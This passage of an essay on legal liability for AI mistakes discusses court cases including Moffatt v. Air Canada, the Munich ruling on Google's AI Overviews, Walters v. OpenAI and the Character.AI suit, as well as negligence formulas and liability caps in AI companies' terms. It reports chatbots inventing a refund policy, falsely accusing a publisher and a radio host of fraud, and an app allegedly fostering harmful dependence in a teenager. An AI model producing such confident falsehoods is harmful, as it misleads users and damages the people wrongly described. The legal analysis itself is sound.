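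A victim could reply that the product is the software that generates the answers, and that its tendency to invent them is a defect. This argument is convincing when a company sells a tool specifically to diagnose disease, but it is less certain to work against the developer of a general chatbot that someone asked about a rash.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, to make it easier to sue anyone whose carelessness led an AI system to cause harm. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's law therefore still governs claims based on carelessness.

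The withdrawal matters less for errors of judgement, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases where an AI system only gave advice and a person then acted on it, on the ground that the harm could be traced to the person's act. This reasoning is close to the argument that the user is responsible because she made the final decision. The caseworker's act is easy to identify, but the applicant would still need to find out why the summary left out her second arrest.

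### "Users can check for themselves"

Two courts not bound by these product rules have heard cases in which companies blamed a wrong answer on the chatbot or on the person who believed it. One was *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. No such policy existed, and Air Canada refused the claim.

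The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called "a remarkable submission". It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind courts.

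A regional court in Munich went further in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. According to the judgment (LG München I, 2026), a search in January 2026 for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "yes". The overview described the publisher as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and often changing its name. It had mixed up the publisher with unrelated businesses.

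The publisher and one of its subsidiaries complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the companies to an online form, which they used. They told the court that a search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

On 28 May the court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement, so Google could not use the legal protection that search engines have for other people's content. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers this theory of liability unusual but the falsehood ordinary.

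Google argued that users could follow the links and generally knew not to trust AI output blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that a company remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. It compared users of the overview to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A newspaper can't defend a false headline that is complete in itself by pointing to a correction inside. The overview was also complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it.

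The court added that if users had to open every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it. The same is true of an asylum summary if the caseworker has to read the whole transcript.

The judges also considered who could prevent the error. Google could compare an overview with its source pages, whereas the publisher could not sue the owners of those pages, because they had never made the accusation. This is close to Calabresi's reasoning, though the court did not calculate anyone's costs.

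Google said in a statement that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That does not answer the court's finding that none of the source pages connected the publisher to the other business. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on 15 June that Google was set to appeal, so a higher court may still overturn the decision.

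The ruling is also narrower than some headlines made it seem. The court issued an interim order that Google stop repeating the claims, which German law allows without proof of fault. It did not award damages. The court did not decide whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained. A duty that begins with a complaint would do little for people who never learn what an AI tool has written about them. The order protects the business that the overview described, and a reader who lost money by believing an overview would have to bring a different kind of claim.

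The decision is consistent with the fines on lawyers who file invented citations. A lawyer owes the court a duty to check citations, while a person searching the web owes the publisher no such duty. In both cases, whoever presents a false statement to others is responsible for it, even if the recipients could have checked it.

Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, concludes from the Canadian and German cases that the law should treat any AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes. If it could escape that liability by using AI, it would have a reason to replace careful staff with error-prone AI.

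This is persuasive when a company uses AI to address the public, as Google and Air Canada did. It is less helpful when a company sells a tool to a professional who then makes her own statement. Schneier also estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on a 10% error rate and five trillion searches a year. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the true number is lower, though probably still very large.

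### Claims against AI makers in the United States

A year before the Munich ruling, a judge in Georgia gave much more weight to warnings and checking. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he soon established that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered any loss.

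Differences between the two cases help explain their outcomes. Google showed its accusation to anyone who ran the search, with no caveat in the text, while ChatGPT showed its accusation to one reader, who did not believe it. Walters also sought damages, which required him to prove fault. Even so, a company can expect its warnings to protect it better from liability in Georgia than in Munich.

Another possible defence is Section 230 of a 1996 American law, which protects internet companies from liability for what other people publish on their services. Schneier argues that an AI overview is different because the company's AI rewrites other people's words. The more of an answer the tool writes itself, the harder it is to describe that answer as someone else's content.

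Someone injured by an AI tool's mistake can usually try two kinds of claim. One is negligence, for which she has to prove that the maker owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her loss. The maker may be liable even though the user's decision came between its mistake and the loss. American courts generally hold that one person's carelessness does not excuse another who could have foreseen it, and makers can usually foresee that users will fail to check a tool's output.

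Courts often judge whether someone took enough care with a formula from the judge Learned Hand, which Htin uses as the basis for a proposal described below. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a summary tool handles 50,000 cases a year and that one in a thousand leads to a loss of $20,000. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If links to the transcript would cost $200,000 and prevent half of that loss, or $500,000, the maker should add them. The cost should be compared with the harm that the precaution prevents, which is often smaller than the total expected loss.

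The second kind of claim, product liability, concerns the product more than the maker's conduct. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced foreseeable harm. The American Law Institute's influential summary of this law adds that a warning does not replace the need for a reasonably safe design. A jury applied this kind of reasoning in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

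American courts have also had to decide whether information can be a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher of an encyclopedia of mushrooms was not liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on it, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The judges said earlier cases about faulty aeronautical charts were different because people use charts as technical tools, like a compass. AI tools could resemble either, since a chatbot that discusses philosophy looks more like the book and software that calculates a drug dose looks more like a chart.

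A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in May 2025, in a case against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself alleged that the app's design had contributed to his death. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, but not those about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The case was about emotional dependence, not a factual mistake, but the distinction could help someone challenge a missing source link or a falsely confident display, since both are design choices.

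### A proposal for separate duties

Htin, writing in the digest of Harvard's *Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that the negligence formula fails when courts apply it to people overseeing AI. If a hospital uses a tool because it detects patterns in a scan that no doctor can see, no amount of effort would let a doctor verify its findings. The burden of precaution in the formula is then effectively infinite. Courts may decide that nobody was negligent, or reason backwards from the accident and blame whoever was nearest. Htin proposes replacing this uncertain burden with specific duties.

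| Party | Proposed duty | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Design the work so that people can really oversee the tool | Have judges record their reasoning before they see a risk score; train staff on the tool's failures |
| Developer | Show that the tool is technically robust | Follow a recognised standard and keep records of doing so |
| Both | Monitor the tool in use | Report serious failures and near misses; fix known faults |

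If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, its developer would be presumed negligent unless it proved that it had followed a recognised process for managing risk. Htin cites Calabresi in support, arguing that a developer can make a model easier to understand once, at less cost than having every customer compensate for an opaque one. Texas law already gives some protection to developers who comply with a risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute.

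Separating the duties improves on a general instruction to keep a human involved, because a deployer could no longer defend itself by showing that someone had clicked "approve". The shared reporting duty would also change which failures count as foreseeable, because a developer could hardly call a failure unexpected once a public database had recorded it many times.

The safe harbour for developers is more doubtful. NIST's framework describes how to manage risk but does not set a maximum error rate, so a developer could document every step and still sell a tool that often leaves out arrests. The presumption might also miss many errors of judgement because they are easy to explain. Anyone who compares the summary with the transcript can see that the arrest is missing and that the caseworker relied on the summary. A better test would be whether the developer had measured how often users notice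 such omissions.

Some of the proposed duties for deployers also go beyond the evidence. Htin would find deployers in breach if they used an opaque system for high-stakes decisions without aids such as maps of the data that influenced its output. In the study of moles described earlier, such heat maps did not help the public resist wrong advice. If a court made them compulsory, employers could get credit for appearing careful while doing little to prevent errors. It would be safer to require evidence that the chosen aid works for the people using it.

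Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm caused by a defect however careful they had been. Strict liability might discourage open-source projects, and it fits poorly with systems that change after release, whereas negligence can require developers to keep updating them. But negligence also leaves some victims uncompensated when everyone took reasonable care. The EU has chosen strict liability for defective software that causes injury, which protects those victims better and puts more of the risk on developers.

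### How contract terms return the risk to customers

AI companies try to settle in advance who is responsible through their terms of use, whatever a court would decide. In its terms of December 2024, OpenAI told users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, and not to treat it as their only source of factual information. In its consumer terms of 2025, Anthropic told users not to rely on output without independently confirming its accuracy. Neither company warranted that its service's answers would be correct.

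OpenAI and Anthropic also capped the damages they would pay. For American consumers, OpenAI's limit was $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic used the same minimum but counted only six months of payments. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, even if a wrong answer had cost them thousands.

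These companies can accept more risk when customers insist. Both have promised to defend business customers against claims that the AI's output infringes copyright, but neither has made the same promise about output that is wrong. Part of the reason is that a customer's choices affect how much harm a wrong answer does, so a full guarantee could make customers careless. But a company that guarantees none of its tool's answers leaves customers to pay for errors that only the company can reduce.

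Courts do not always enforce such terms. In Britain, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and other terms in a consumer contract must be fair. American courts can refuse to apply a term that is unconscionable, meaning grossly one-sided and imposed on someone who had no real choice. California's highest court held in 1963 that a hospital could not make patients give up the right to sue for negligence as a condition of treatment, because they needed the service and could not bargain. A user who pays for a chatbot to plan holidays would find that argument harder to make. The EU's product liability rules go further and prevent companies from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

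Contracts also generally bind only the people who agree to them. The publisher in Munich did not accept any terms by appearing in a search result, and a patient does not accept a software company's terms when a doctor consults its tool. Such people can sue the company despite any liability cap it has agreed with its customers.

The company may still recover the money. OpenAI's 2024 terms required business users to cover its losses from third-party claims over their use of the service, as far as the law allowed. The EU's product liability rules protect the injured person's claim but do not generally stop businesses from agreeing who finally pays. A hospital that accepts such a clause could have to pay for a fault in a model it did not train and cannot inspect.
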